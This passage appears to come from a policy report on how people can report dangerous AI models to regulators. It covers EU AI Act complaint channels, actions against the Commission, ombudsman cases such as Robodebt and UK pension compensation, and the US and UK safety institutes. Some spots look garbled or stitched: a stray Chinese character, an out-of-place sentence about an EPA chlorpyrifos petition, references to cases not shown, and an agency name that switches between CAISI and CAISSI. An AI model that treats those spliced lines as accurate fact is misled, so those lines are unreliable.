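| Scientific panel alert (Article 90) | A panel of 60 independent experts | General-purpose models that may pose a concrete risk across the EU, or that may qualify for the stricter rules | No |

Two restrictions make the complaint tool narrow. The first is that it covers only AI systems (the products people use) that fall under the Office's exclusive competence. According to PPC Land, these are systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, such as Facebook, YouTube and Google Search. National authorities handle most other systems, including those that run critical infrastructure.

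The second restriction matters more for anyone worried about a dangerous model. The European Commission tells people not to use the tool for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain nearly all the duties on general-purpose models:

- Article 53 requires developers to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.
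- Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.
- Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", the most advanced ones. Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

A member of the public can use the tool to complain that a chatbot doesn't tell people it is an AI, but not that the chatbot's maker never tested whether the model could hack into power stations, which is surely the worse failure.

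The downstream channel covers Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that a company must give reasons for its complaint and show that it qualifies as a "downstream provider", meaning it has built an AI system on someone else's model. Limiting the channel to these companies makes some sense, because they depend on the model's documentation and may be the first to notice that it is missing or wrong.

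Companies that might complain about a developer also depend on it as a supplier. A start-up that complains has to give its name, and the developer can get access to the file when it defends itself, as PPC Land points out. The Commission keeps personal data from the file for ten years after closing it. Many companies would rather negotiate with a supplier or switch to another. They also have more reason to complain about missing paperwork than about a danger to strangers.

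The whistleblower tool is better suited to reports of serious danger. Employees and others who work with a developer can anonymously submit a report, answer the Office's questions, and follow the report's progress through a secure inbox. Unlike the public, they can report problems with models as well as systems. But researchers with no professional connection to the developer can't use the tool, and some of the most useful evidence comes from outsiders, such as the researchers who exposed the RubyGems incident by publishing it themselves.

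Under Article 90, the scientific panel that advises the Office and national authorities "may" send a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission "may" then use its powers to assess the matter. Article 90 gives the public no right to petition the panel and doesn't require the Commission to answer it. The Commission would still find an alert hard to ignore, because it chose the panel's experts for their knowledge of these risks.

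The division of supervision between the Office and national authorities also makes it harder to know where to complain. Suppose one company builds an AI agent on another company's model and the agent starts attacking websites. The national authority supervises the agent and the Office supervises the model, so someone who reports the attack needs to know whether the agent or the model caused it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents complicate this split and that the split could delay intervention. The Office can refer a misdirected complaint to a national authority with the sender's consent, but it doesn't have to.

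### What Article 85 requires

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, complaints to a market surveillance authority must be "taken into account" in its work, and the authority must handle them under its own procedures. The Office acts as the market surveillance authority for the systems it supervises.

The duty to take complaints "into account" is weak. An authority probably breaches this duty if its staff delete complaints unread. But one that reads a complaint, adds it to a database and does nothing more can say that it will consider the complaint when it next sets priorities. Article 85 doesn't mention investigating the complaint or telling the sender what happened, and it sets no deadline. EU data protection law requires all of these in some form and lets people go to court if they hear nothing for three months, but the AI Act has no such court remedy.

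The Commission promises complainants a reference number and confidential treatment, and says it will tell them if their complaint falls outside the Office's remit. Complainants may therefore hear less if their complaint is within the remit.

Whistleblowers are a little better off if they go to a national authority. An EU directive requires member states to ensure that these authorities normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. The directive is addressed to member states, so these deadlines don't bind the AI Office.

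Under the code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed, a developer has five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. The Office has no deadline for replying to anyone else who reports the same danger.

### Taking the Commission to court

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so a disappointed complainant would have to sue the Commission in the EU's own courts. Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows an "action for failure to act". It works like this:

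1. The complainant formally calls on the Commission to take a specific step.
2. The Commission has two months to define its position. A refusal counts, and normally ends the claim that it failed to act. A letter saying only that staff are still looking into the matter generally doesn't count.
3. If the Commission hasn't defined its position, the complainant has another two months to sue.
4. If the complainant wins, the court declares that the Commission acted unlawfully. The Commission must then comply with the judgment, but the court doesn't choose the measures for it.

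A complainant will find it hard to show that the Commission had a duty to act and that it owed the complainant anything. In *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989), a Belgian banana trader thought that France's rules for its banana market broke EU law. It asked the Commission to bring a case against France and sued the Commission when it didn't. The Court of Justice rejected the action as inadmissible, holding that the Commission has discretion over whether to start such a case, so individuals have no right to demand that it take a particular position.

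The reasoning in *Star Fruit* carries over easily to complaints about companies, although the case concerned proceedings against a member state and so doesn't directly settle whether someone can make the Commission act against a company. It carries over because the AI Act mostly provides that the Commission "may" request documents, evaluate a model or impose a fine. In addition, a private person can usually sue the Commission for failing to act only if the missing measure should have been addressed to them or would have affected them directly and individually. An order to OpenAI to improve its security would protect millions of people, so any one of them would find it very hard to meet this test.

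Private complainants do sometimes win. In *Gestevisión Telecinco v Commission* (1998), a Spanish television company had complained that its publicly owned competitors were receiving unlawful state aid. After 47 months the Commission still hadn't decided whether to open a full investigation into the first complaint, and the court ruled that this was too long. The company was a competitor with recognised rights in state aid procedure, and only the Commission could decide whether the aid was compatible with EU law.

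A downstream provider could try a similar argument. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, Article 89(2) explicitly gives downstream providers a right to complain, and missing documentation can harm a particular company's business. The argument is far from certain to work, because a right to complain doesn't necessarily include a right to a decision. An ordinary user or an independent researcher would have a much weaker case.

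Member states and the European Parliament don't have to show a personal stake to sue the Commission, and they can bring something close to a US deadline suit. Sweden did so in 2014, after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for adopting criteria to identify chemicals that disrupt hormones. The court ruled against the Commission about a year and a half later, in *Sweden v Commission* (2015), and the Commission adopted the criteria in 2017. Parliament could also sue if the Commission missed a clear deadline in the AI Act, but it couldn't use such a suit to make the Office investigate a particular company.

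A complainant can also go to the European Ombudsman, who doesn't require a personal stake but can't order the Commission to do anything.

### Suing a national authority

Complaints about most AI systems go to national authorities, which complainants sue in national courts under national rules. Germany has a well-established "action for inaction" (*Untätigkeitsklage*). If an authority doesn't decide an application within a reasonable time and has no sufficient reason for the delay, the applicant can go to an administrative court, normally after three months. If the court finds the delay justified, it pauses the case and sets a new deadline.

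This works well for someone waiting for a building permit, who has applied for a decision and may be entitled to it. But a person who reports an AI system is asking the authority to act against someone else. German courts generally require claimants to show that the law they rely on protects their own interests and not just the public's. A job applicant rejected by a faulty AI system might be able to show this once the rules for high-risk systems apply, but someone worried about AI in general would not.

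It's also unclear whether Article 85 entitles a complainant to any decision. The best claim might simply be that the authority has to follow its own complaint procedure. EU market surveillance law requires authorities to have procedures for following up complaints, so a court could check whether staff had used them without deciding whether the AI system was dangerous. A German court that was unsure what Article 85 requires could ask the Court of Justice. The answer would bind courts throughout the EU and might help complainants more than winning the original case.

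None of this helps where there is no authority to sue. The April 2026 count of eight member states with a contact point matched the figure in a March European Parliament briefing that 高 cites. The count may overstate how many had a working authority, because a government can name a contact point before it gives anyone the staff or legal powers to handle complaints. It could also understate the number if some countries had authorities but hadn't told the Commission. When enforcement began in August, the Commission was still reminding governments to designate their authorities properly and give them enough resources (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

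### Should the Office have to answer?

The Commission wants to decide for itself when to use its powers. An official told Soares that the Office would keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers while monitoring concerns from national regulators and citizens. Virkkunen similarly said that the Office did not send the August request to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

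There is a good argument for the AI Office not treating every disclosure as the start of a prosecution. A few dozen people have to supervise companies with far more staff and money, and developers may share more information, and share it sooner, if the office takes this approach.

Many of the critics accept that the Office has to prioritise. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. She worries that it won't use its powers early enough, since the first three to six months "are likely to set the tone for years". The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, described Europe's response to the Hugging Face break-in as "silence". Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party family as the Commission's president, said enforcement was not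 at the level he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

The critics' case became stronger in October, when it emerged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were inadequate. In an open letter to EU leaders, three advocacy groups and several researchers asked the Commission to escalate if necessary, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

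The Commission may also have reasons for caution unrelated to safety. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Uuk notes a New York Times report that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act. These concerns aren't illegitimate, but a complainant who gets no answer can't tell whether the Office thought the evidence was weak or the political risk of a fine too great.

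EU competition law offers a compromise that the Commission already uses. Since *Automec v Commission* (1992), the Commission has been free to set its own priorities by rejecting complaints about cases that aren't important enough to the EU. But it must first examine the facts carefully, and it must give complainants its reasons, which they can challenge in court.

The AI Office could adopt a lighter procedure, such as sending each complainant a short reply with reasons within three months, without giving them the right to sue. The workload would depend on how many complaints arrive, and a chatbot can write a plausible one in seconds. Even so, it seems wrong to let the Office leave a well-documented report of a dangerous model unanswered because other people might send bad ones.

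### An illustration: a researcher in Spain

Suppose a security researcher in Valencia tests a general-purpose model that an American company already sells in the EU. She finds that it can take over the control systems of water treatment plants without human help. The company has told the public that it tested for this ability and found nothing worrying. She thinks that it assessed the risk badly and so broke Article 55. She could try the following:

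1. **The complaint tool.** The Office doesn't accept complaints about Article 55 here. She could complain about the company's chatbot instead, since the Office supervises systems built by the developer of the underlying model. But the main rules now in force for chatbots ban certain harmful practices and require disclosure that people are talking to an AI. Being able to attack a water plant doesn't in itself break either. The Office would probably tell her that her complaint was outside its remit.
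2. **Spain's AI agency, AESIA.** Spain created this agency before the Act was even in force, so she at least has somewhere to write. It can't enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can ask the Commission to use its powers if it needs this for its own work, but she can't make it ask. Under Spain's law on administrative procedure, reporting a breach doesn't by itself make someone a party to the case, so she would have trouble insisting on a decision.
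3. **The downstream channel.** She can't use it as a researcher. A start-up that builds on the model could file for her, if it were willing to accuse its own supplier. She might also qualify by releasing a small tool of her own that runs on the model, because the Act counts people who offer AI systems free of charge as providers. The Office might see this as a trick, but the definition doesn't obviously exclude it.
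4. **The whistleblower tool.** This is open to her only if she has a professional connection to the company. If it had hired her to test the model, she could report everything anonymously. Because she did the same work independently, she can't.
5. **The scientific panel.** She could email one of its members, who might persuade the panel to send an alert. This is probably her best chance of getting an expert to read the evidence, but the panel doesn't have to respond and the Office doesn't have to act on an alert.

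If none of this worked, she could formally call on the Commission to evaluate the model. She could then sue if it hadn't defined its position after two months. A refusal would normally end the case. If the Commission stayed silent, *Star Fruit* would be a serious obstacle, and she would also struggle to show that the evaluation concerned her more than it concerned other people who drink tap water.

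She could still email her evidence to the Office. The staff are free to read it and would probably want to. The Office can open an inquiry based on information from any source.

Her other option is to publish. Within a week of the researchers' report on RubyGems, the Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Any of the formal routes is likely to be slower. But those researchers described something that had already happened. If she published enough detail to convince a sceptical regulator, she might also teach others how to attack a water plant.

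## What parliamentary ombudsmen can and cannot make agencies do

If the AI Office ignored the researcher in Valencia, she would probably fail in court, but she could complain to the European Ombudsman for free. The Ombudsman can't give the Commission orders, but can inspect its files and say publicly that it behaved badly.

### How the institution works

Sweden's parliament elected the first ombudsman, Lars Augustin Mannerheim, in 1810. The crown already had an official who supervised the administration, and parliament wanted its own. Mannerheim could prosecute officials who broke the law or neglected their duties. Swedish ombudsmen still can, though they now rely mostly on published criticism. Denmark's ombudsman started work in 1955. The UK, Australia and the EU followed in 1967, 1977 and 1995, with ombudsmen who can only make recommendations.

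A complaint to the European Ombudsman goes roughly like this:

1. The complainant first raises the problem with the EU institution. If that fails, they have two years from when they learned of the problem to complain. EU citizens and residents can do this, and so can European Ombudsman's other eligible complainants, companies and associations.
2. The Ombudsman decides whether to open an inquiry. She can also open one on her own initiative.
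3. Her staff put questions to the institution, meet its officials and inspect its files. EU law requires the institution to cooperate.
4. If she finds maladministration, she can recommend a remedy. The institution has three months to reply.
5. If it refuses, she can close the case with a public criticism or send a special report to the European Parliament, which can hold hearings and pass resolutions but can't order the institution to comply either.

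The ombudsman has to stay out of disputes that are before a court. A complaint to her doesn't extend the deadline for suing, which is often two months, so someone who waits for her answer may lose the chance to go to court.

"Maladministration" includes breaking the law, but also being unfair, giving no reasons, or ignoring letters. This helps people who report AI hazards. The AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to answer them, but in its general code of conduct the Commission promises to reply to letters within 15 working days. A court probably wouldn't enforce that promise for someone with no legal stake in the matter, but the Ombudsman can criticise the Commission for breaking it.

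The UK's Parliamentary Ombudsman is harder to reach. Complaints about government departments have to go through a member of Parliament, and the complainant must claim to have personally suffered an injustice. The office may therefore be unable to take up a complaint from someone who only fears a future AI accident. The US has no federal equivalent, though members of Congress often follow up with agencies on behalf of constituents.

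### Complaints about silence

Ombudsmen are most effective when an institution hasn't replied. In June 2025, someone in Spain complained that the Commission had missed the deadline for answering a request for the Spanish version of its guidelines on banned AI practices. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry three weeks later and closed it in October because the Commission had replied. Her *Decision on the European Commission's failure to take a final decision* (2025) notes that the inquiry didn't concern the substance of the request.

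In June 2026, several campaign groups wrote to the European Commission, arguing that the business interests of Jim Hagemann Snabe, its special envoy for industrial AI and the chairman of Siemens, could compromise his impartiality. The Commission didn't answer. According to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026), by September the Ombudsman had opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to reply.

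The European Ombudsman sometimes gets an agency to act, not just to send a written reply. Her *Annual Report 2025* describes a request for 76 documents about conditions in migration facilities in Cyprus. The EU's asylum agency had released two, and after an inquiry it released 64 more.

If the AI Office ignored the Valencia researcher's email about water plants, this procedure would probably get her a reply within a few months. She could also learn whether anyone opened her email and what they did with it, because the Ombudsman's staff can check the file. She wouldn't learn this through any formal complaint route. But the staff aren't equipped to judge whether the model is dangerous. If the Office replied that it had noted her concerns and was monitoring the situation, the Ombudsman might consider the matter settled.

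### The energy rules for AI models

One of the Ombudsman's AI cases began with a legislator's complaint about energy data. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency* that the technical documentation required by Article 53 of the AI Act for general-purpose models must include how much energy a model uses. If a developer doesn't know this figure, it can base it on the computing resources it used.

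Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code has a form for energy data, but the Green Software Foundation points out that a developer can claim an exemption if it lacks "critical information" from its computer or chip supplier. Since many developers rent their computing power, the exemption could apply often.

In July 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislature, urged the Commission to close the loophole when it assessed whether the code was adequate (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole, not amend parts of it. By the end of October, he had complained to the Ombudsman, arguing that the exemption contradicted the Act and made the duty unenforceable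 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* sets out what she wanted from the Commission:

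- a response to Lagodinsky's specific concerns about energy reporting;
- an explanation of why it thought it had no power to assess individual parts of the code;
- its reasoning for deciding whether to approve the code through an implementing act, a legal measure that would give the code "general validity" across the EU;
- a first meeting on these questions by 20 March 2026.

These were requests for explanations. She did not ask the Commission to remove the exemption at this stage.

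Lagodinsky had a decent legal argument. Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office and a board of national representatives to assess whether codes cover the obligations in Article 53, and it's hard to see how they could do that without looking at individual parts of a code. The Commission's best reply is that outside experts drafted the code and companies signed it voluntarily, so rewriting one clause afterwards could undermine the whole arrangement. The Commission had a stronger position on the implementing act, because the Act says only that it "may" adopt one.

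Anjinho announced on 8 October 2026 that she had closed the inquiry, almost a year after the complaint. *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (European Ombudsman, 2026) summarises the result in its title. Encouragement is milder than the recommendation that normally follows a finding of maladministration, and it suggests that the Commission had not yet met those objectives.

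The Commission doesn't appear to have withdrawn the exemption or adopted an implementing act. It has commissioned a study on measuring the energy use and emissions of AI and consulted on a possible measurement framework and an energy label, as Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports. This work was part of a wider plan, so the inquiry may have done little to prompt it. If the EU agrees on a way to estimate energy use, developers will find it harder to justify leaving the form blank.

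This is a modest result for a complainant with unusual expertise and public standing. But a court would probably have given him less, because an individual legislator who dislikes a voluntary code would struggle to show that it affects him directly. The Ombudsman at least made the Commission defend a legal position it had previously only asserted.

Anjinho had already opened another inquiry in 2025, into the technical standards for AI. These standards matter because the Act presumes that systems built to them meet the corresponding rules. A civil society group complained that the two private bodies writing them don't have to disclose who is involved, that they don't publish minutes of their meetings, and that the process gave some interests too much weight. On 27 November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to make this work more transparent (the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance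 transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Anjinho has no authority over the two bodies, but the Commission has some influence over them because it requested the standards.

### When the Commission says no

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create and report to the Commission each year. A journalist asked for the 2023 report by X, the social media company, and the Commission refused without examining whether it could be released. According to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*, the Commission argued that disclosure could harm X's commercial interests, an ongoing investigation into the company, and an independent audit.

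The Ombudsman's office opened an inquiry in September 2024. X later published a redacted version of the report. In 2025 Anjinho found maladministration because the Commission had presumed that it could withhold the whole document. She recommended that the Commission review the text and release as much as possible, perhaps including passages X had redacted.

The Commission didn't follow the recommendation. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission in refusing to disclose how X* that Anjinho closed the case on 7 May 2026 by confirming her finding and expressing regret. The ruling, some 20 months after the inquiry opened, was in the journalist's favour but got him nothing more from the Commission. He could instead have asked the EU's General Court to annul the refusal. That would have cost money and might have taken as long, but the Commission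 would have had to obey if it lost.

The dispute could easily recur with AI. Developers of the most advanced models also send the AI Office documents about risk, and the Commission could give the same reasons for keeping them secret. Some of those reasons would be good, since a file on a model's weaknesses may help someone attack it. Anjinho argued only that the Commission should read a document before deciding that all of it is too sensitive to release.

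She did no better with a complaint about delay. Companies need the Commission's authorisation to use certain especially dangerous chemicals, but those that apply in time can usually continue using them until it decides, so they benefit from delay, as companies do with petitions against generic drugs. In 2024 the Ombudsman's office found that the Commission took 14.5 months on average to draft a decision, against a legal limit of three. It recommended faster procedures and the prompt rejection of applications that lacked information. The Commission did neither, and Anjinho closed the case in 2025 by repeating the criticism.

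An inquiry also doesn't stop an institution from going ahead with its plans. The Brussels Times' *How the European Ombudsman closed an inquiry on the protection of wolves* describes an inquiry that began in October 2024, after a complaint that the Commission had too little scientific evidence for weakening the protection of wolves. By the time the inquiry closed a year later, Parliament had already voted to weaken that protection.

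Anjinho's most relevant inquiry for people who report AI hazards began only recently, on 3 December 2026. It examines how the Commission handles infringement complaints, which allege that a member state has broken EU law (the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission's handling of infringement complaints* (2026)). Complaints about AI companies are a different category, but someone could file an infringement complaint against a government that hadn't set up an authority to enforce the AI Act.

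This kind of inquiry has a good precedent. *Star Fruit* had left people who filed infringement complaints with almost no rights in court. The Ombudsman's office looked into their treatment in 1997, and in 2002 the Commission committed to registering complaints, normally deciding within a year whether to open a case or close the file, and warning complainants before closing so that they could respond. The AI Office could make similar promises without changing the law. The Commission could still break them, which is presumably one of the things Anjinho will examine.

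### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused far more harm than any of these disputes, and an ombudsman investigated it early enough to have prevented most of that harm. The scheme, a fairly simple automated system for finding welfare overpayments, began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded the next year.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The system divided her annual earnings, taken from tax office data, by 26 and counted A$1,000 as income in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits. Unless she could show that this was wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years old, the government told her to pay money back.

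Entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so an average couldn't prove that they owed anything. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that the law didn't allow averaging in this way, but the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, went ahead with it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation in January 2017, after many complaints, and reported in April. It found serious problems with the letters people received, how easily they could use the website, the help vulnerable people got, and the department's planning of the scheme. It made eight recommendations, which the departments accepted. But it also said the debts were accurate based on the information the department had at the time, and it reached no conclusion on whether averaging was lawful.

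A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". She found that officials at both departments had acted to mislead and impede the Ombudsman. They held back the 2014 legal advice, at least at first, and relied on newer advice that averaging could be acceptable as a last resort. They also gave the Ombudsman a misleading account of how earlier legal doubts had been resolved.

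The Ombudsman's office also contributed to the failure. It had powers to demand documents but relied mostly on cooperation, and it let the department it was investigating suggest wording for the report. The most important question was whether the scheme was legal, and the office didn't pursue it to an answer even though it had seen signs that the scheme might need new legislation. An office that depends on good relations with departments has an understandable reason to avoid accusing one of breaking the law.

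For the next two and a half years, officials and ministers could cite the report in the scheme's defence. A lawsuit stopped Robodebt. Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that it wasn't valid. A judge in a later class action put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.76 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government refunded what it had collected and paid compensation.

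An ombudsman's report can make things worse if it examines only part of a problem and the agency presents the report as evidence that nothing is wrong. The same could happen if an ombudsman reviewed how quickly an AI oversight body answered hazard reports but not whether it had understood them. Holmes recommended that department heads and their staff have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations. Such a duty would have made the officials' conduct riskier for them, but an investigator would still have had to ask whether the scheme was legal.

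### Women's state pensions in the UK

The UK ombudsman, by contrast, faced a government that accepted it had made a mistake but wouldn't pay compensation. In 1995 Parliament decided to raise women's state pension age from 60 to 65, in stages from 2010. A 2011 law sped this up. Many women born in the 1950s said they had learned of the change too late to plan for it.

In 2021 the Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the Department for Work and Pensions had been 28 months late in writing to women born in the 1950s about the rise in their State Pension age. In the final report, published in March 2024, the Ombudsman concluded that some women had lost the chance to make informed choices about work and retirement, and recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 each. That could cost up to £10.5 billion, depending on how many women qualified. Ombudsmen normally wait to see how a department responds,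 but this one doubted that the department would pay and asked Parliament to step in straight away.

In December 2024 Liz Kendall, then the minister responsible, apologised for the 28-month delay but refused to pay any compensation. She argued that most of the women had known the pension age was rising, and that research showed few people read or remember letters they hadn't asked for. She also thought a flat payment to everyone would be unfair to taxpayers.

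Campaigners sought judicial review. A month before the hearing, the government withdrew Kendall's decision because officials had not shown her a 2007 survey that might have been relevant. Her successor, Pat McFadden, reconsidered the matter and refused again in January 2026. A court case also forced EPA to decide the chlorpyrifos petition, but the petitioners did not get the decision they wanted.

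The leading case on when ministers may reject an ombudsman's findings is *R (Bradley) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008). Tens of thousands of people had lost much of their workplace pensions when their employers' schemes collapsed. The ombudsman found that official leaflets had misled them about how safe the schemes were, and the minister rejected the finding.

In *Bradley*, the Court of Appeal held that an ombudsman's findings don't bind ministers. But a minister can't reject a finding just because he prefers his own view, even if that view is reasonable. He needs a good reason to set aside the conclusion of an independent official who has investigated the facts, and a court can check that reason. The minister in *Bradley* had no good reason to reject the finding about the leaflets, so the court ruled that his rejection was unlawful.

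Ministers have much more freedom to reject recommendations than findings, especially when the recommendations are expensive, because how to spend public money is a political decision. A government can therefore accept that it made a mistake but reject the remedy. Kendall also disputed how far the late letters had harmed anyone, which is partly a question of fact. That made her decision easier to challenge under *Bradley*, and may help explain why the government chose to make the decision again once the missing survey turned up.

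### Why compliance rates look so good

Agencies usually do what ombudsmen ask. EU institutions complied with 90% of the European Ombudsman's proposals in 2014 and 77% in 2018, according to the Ombudsman's published figures, and the UK ombudsman describes refusals as extremely rare. But the European Commission refused to comply in a case about X, and the UK government refused in one about pensions. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for years after the departments responsible accepted all of the ombudsman's recommendations.

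Part of the explanation is that a compliance rate counts a request for an apology the same as a request for billions of pounds. Suppose an ombudsman makes 100 recommendations in a year. Ninety-nine ask for £500 each and one asks for £10 billion. If the government refuses only the last, it has a compliance rate of 99% and has paid £49,500, or about 0.0005% of the total. The real cases follow much the same pattern:

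| What the ombudsman wanted | What it would have cost the public body | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reply about the Spanish text of AI guidelines | A letter | The Commission replied |
| Documents about facilities in Cyprus | Some staff time and embarrassment | The agency released most of them |
| A proper look at X's risk report | Staff time and probably a dispute with X | The Commission refused |
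| Faster decisions on dangerous chemicals | New procedures | The Commission didn't change them |
| Compensation for late pension letters | Up to £10.5 billion | The government refused twice |

Ombudsmen also choose what to recommend, and one who expects a refusal may ask for less. This keeps the compliance rate high without requiring agencies to do anything difficult. The energy inquiry could be an example, since an institution can hardly reject encouragement, but Anjinho may simply have thought that the Commission's conduct wasn't maladministration.

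Compliance rates also miss recommendations that an ombudsman should have made but didn't. In the Robodebt case, the departments could follow all eight of the ombudsman's recommendations because none of them required the scheme to stop.

The high rates still matter, because most people who complain want a reply, a correction or a document, and an ombudsman can often get these faster and more cheaply than a court. Institutions comply partly because it is easier than arguing. An ombudsman is well placed to help someone who wants the AI Office to explain why it closed a report, but not someone who wants it to keep a profitable model off the market.

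In expensive cases, an ombudsman needs a parliament that is willing to oppose the executive. This is difficult in the UK, where the government usually controls a majority in the House of Commons. In January 2025 MPs voted by 105 to 0 to let a colleague introduce a bill on compensation for the pension delay, but most MPs did not vote and the bill did not become law. The European Parliament is more independent of the Commission than the Commons is of the government, but it has little time to deal with individual complaints.

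Parliamentary pressure sometimes works, even when an oversight body is the one that failed. In 2008 the UK ombudsman found that regulators had repeatedly failed to supervise Equitable Life properly, an insurer that had promised more than it could pay. The government disputed several of the findings, and a court ruled in 2009 that it had rejected some of them without good reason. Many candidates at the 2010 election then pledged to support the policyholders, and the new coalition government promised compensation. The government estimated the policyholders' losses at about £4.3 billion and set aside £1.5 billion to compensate them.

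## AI safety institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom

The US and UK governments employ many of their best AI experts in two safety institutes, which often test models before public release. That makes them natural places to send a hazard report, but no statute requires either institute to read one.

### What the US centre can do

The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and CAISSI, its current name, in 2026.

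CAISI can't block or delay a model. NIST lists its functions as evaluations, guidelines and help with voluntary standards, and a developer that dislikes an evaluation can release the model anyway. CAISI can publish its findings only if the administration lets it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration stopped it from publishing assessments in June 2026. But NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the ban either didn't last or didn't cover foreign models.

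Within the Commerce Department, the power to stop a release lies with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, rather than with CAISSI. On 12 June 2026 the bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide, and the bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Transformer, CAISSI seems to have tested the technology days before the suspension, but its results had little influence on the decision. In April, the White House had removed CAISSI's new head four days after he started.

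A hazard report might therefore have more effect if sent to the bureau than to CAISI. But the sender would be even less likely to get a court to make the bureau act, because the main export control statute exempts decisions made under it from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA).

### Why a court couldn't order CAISSI to act

Suppose a biologist emails CAISI evidence that a new model gives working instructions for making a dangerous virus, and hears nothing for a year. She could sue for unreasonable delay, but under *Norton* a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. No statute requires CAISI to test the model, warn anyone or write back.

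The biologist's lawyer could cite the Administrative Procedure Act's rule that agencies must finish work within a reasonable time, as the chlorpyrifos petitioners did. But the pesticide statute gave them a right to petition, whereas the biologist didn't ask in her email for any decision she is entitled to.

She might do better with a rulemaking petition asking NIST to issue a guideline on testing models for this ability. NIST would probably have to answer, though it could argue that a voluntary technical guideline isn't a "rule". Even if NIST issued the guideline, developers could ignore it.

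### Records, audits and money

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the biologist, like anyone else, a right to request records from CAISI. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, and if it doesn't, she can sue without showing any other injury. She could ask for all emails about her report and find out whether anybody opened it. FOIA doesn't require the agency to act on the report, but journalists and Congress would be interested in emails showing that staff agreed with her and then did nothing.

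The Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Commerce Department's inspector general could both examine how CAISI handles hazard reports. The GAO works mainly on requests from Congress, while the inspector general accepts complaints from anyone and chooses which to pursue. Both can only recommend changes.

Congress can question CAISI's officials and attach conditions to its funding. Transformer reports that CAISI has about $15 million in funding this year, and that the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Cutting CAISI's budget would be a poor penalty for ignoring reports, because it would reduce the staff available to read them.

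### The suit over the White House framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that gave agencies 60 days to agree a voluntary framework with developers. Developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to their most capable models, and "trusted partners" would then get the models before everyone else. On 3 August an unnamed official told Axios that the framework was finished but declined to describe it, adding that the government doesn't broadcast everything that is unclassified.

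Four days later Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury, but not to NIST. In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), the group asked for the complete text of the framework and asked who was taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority. It asked the same questions about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and the government share information about software flaws.

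According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the cyber director's office said it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. The Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury missed the 10-day limit for deciding whether to speed up the request, and the science office asked the group to resend it by another route. On 1 September the group sued all four, asking for the records by the end of the month.

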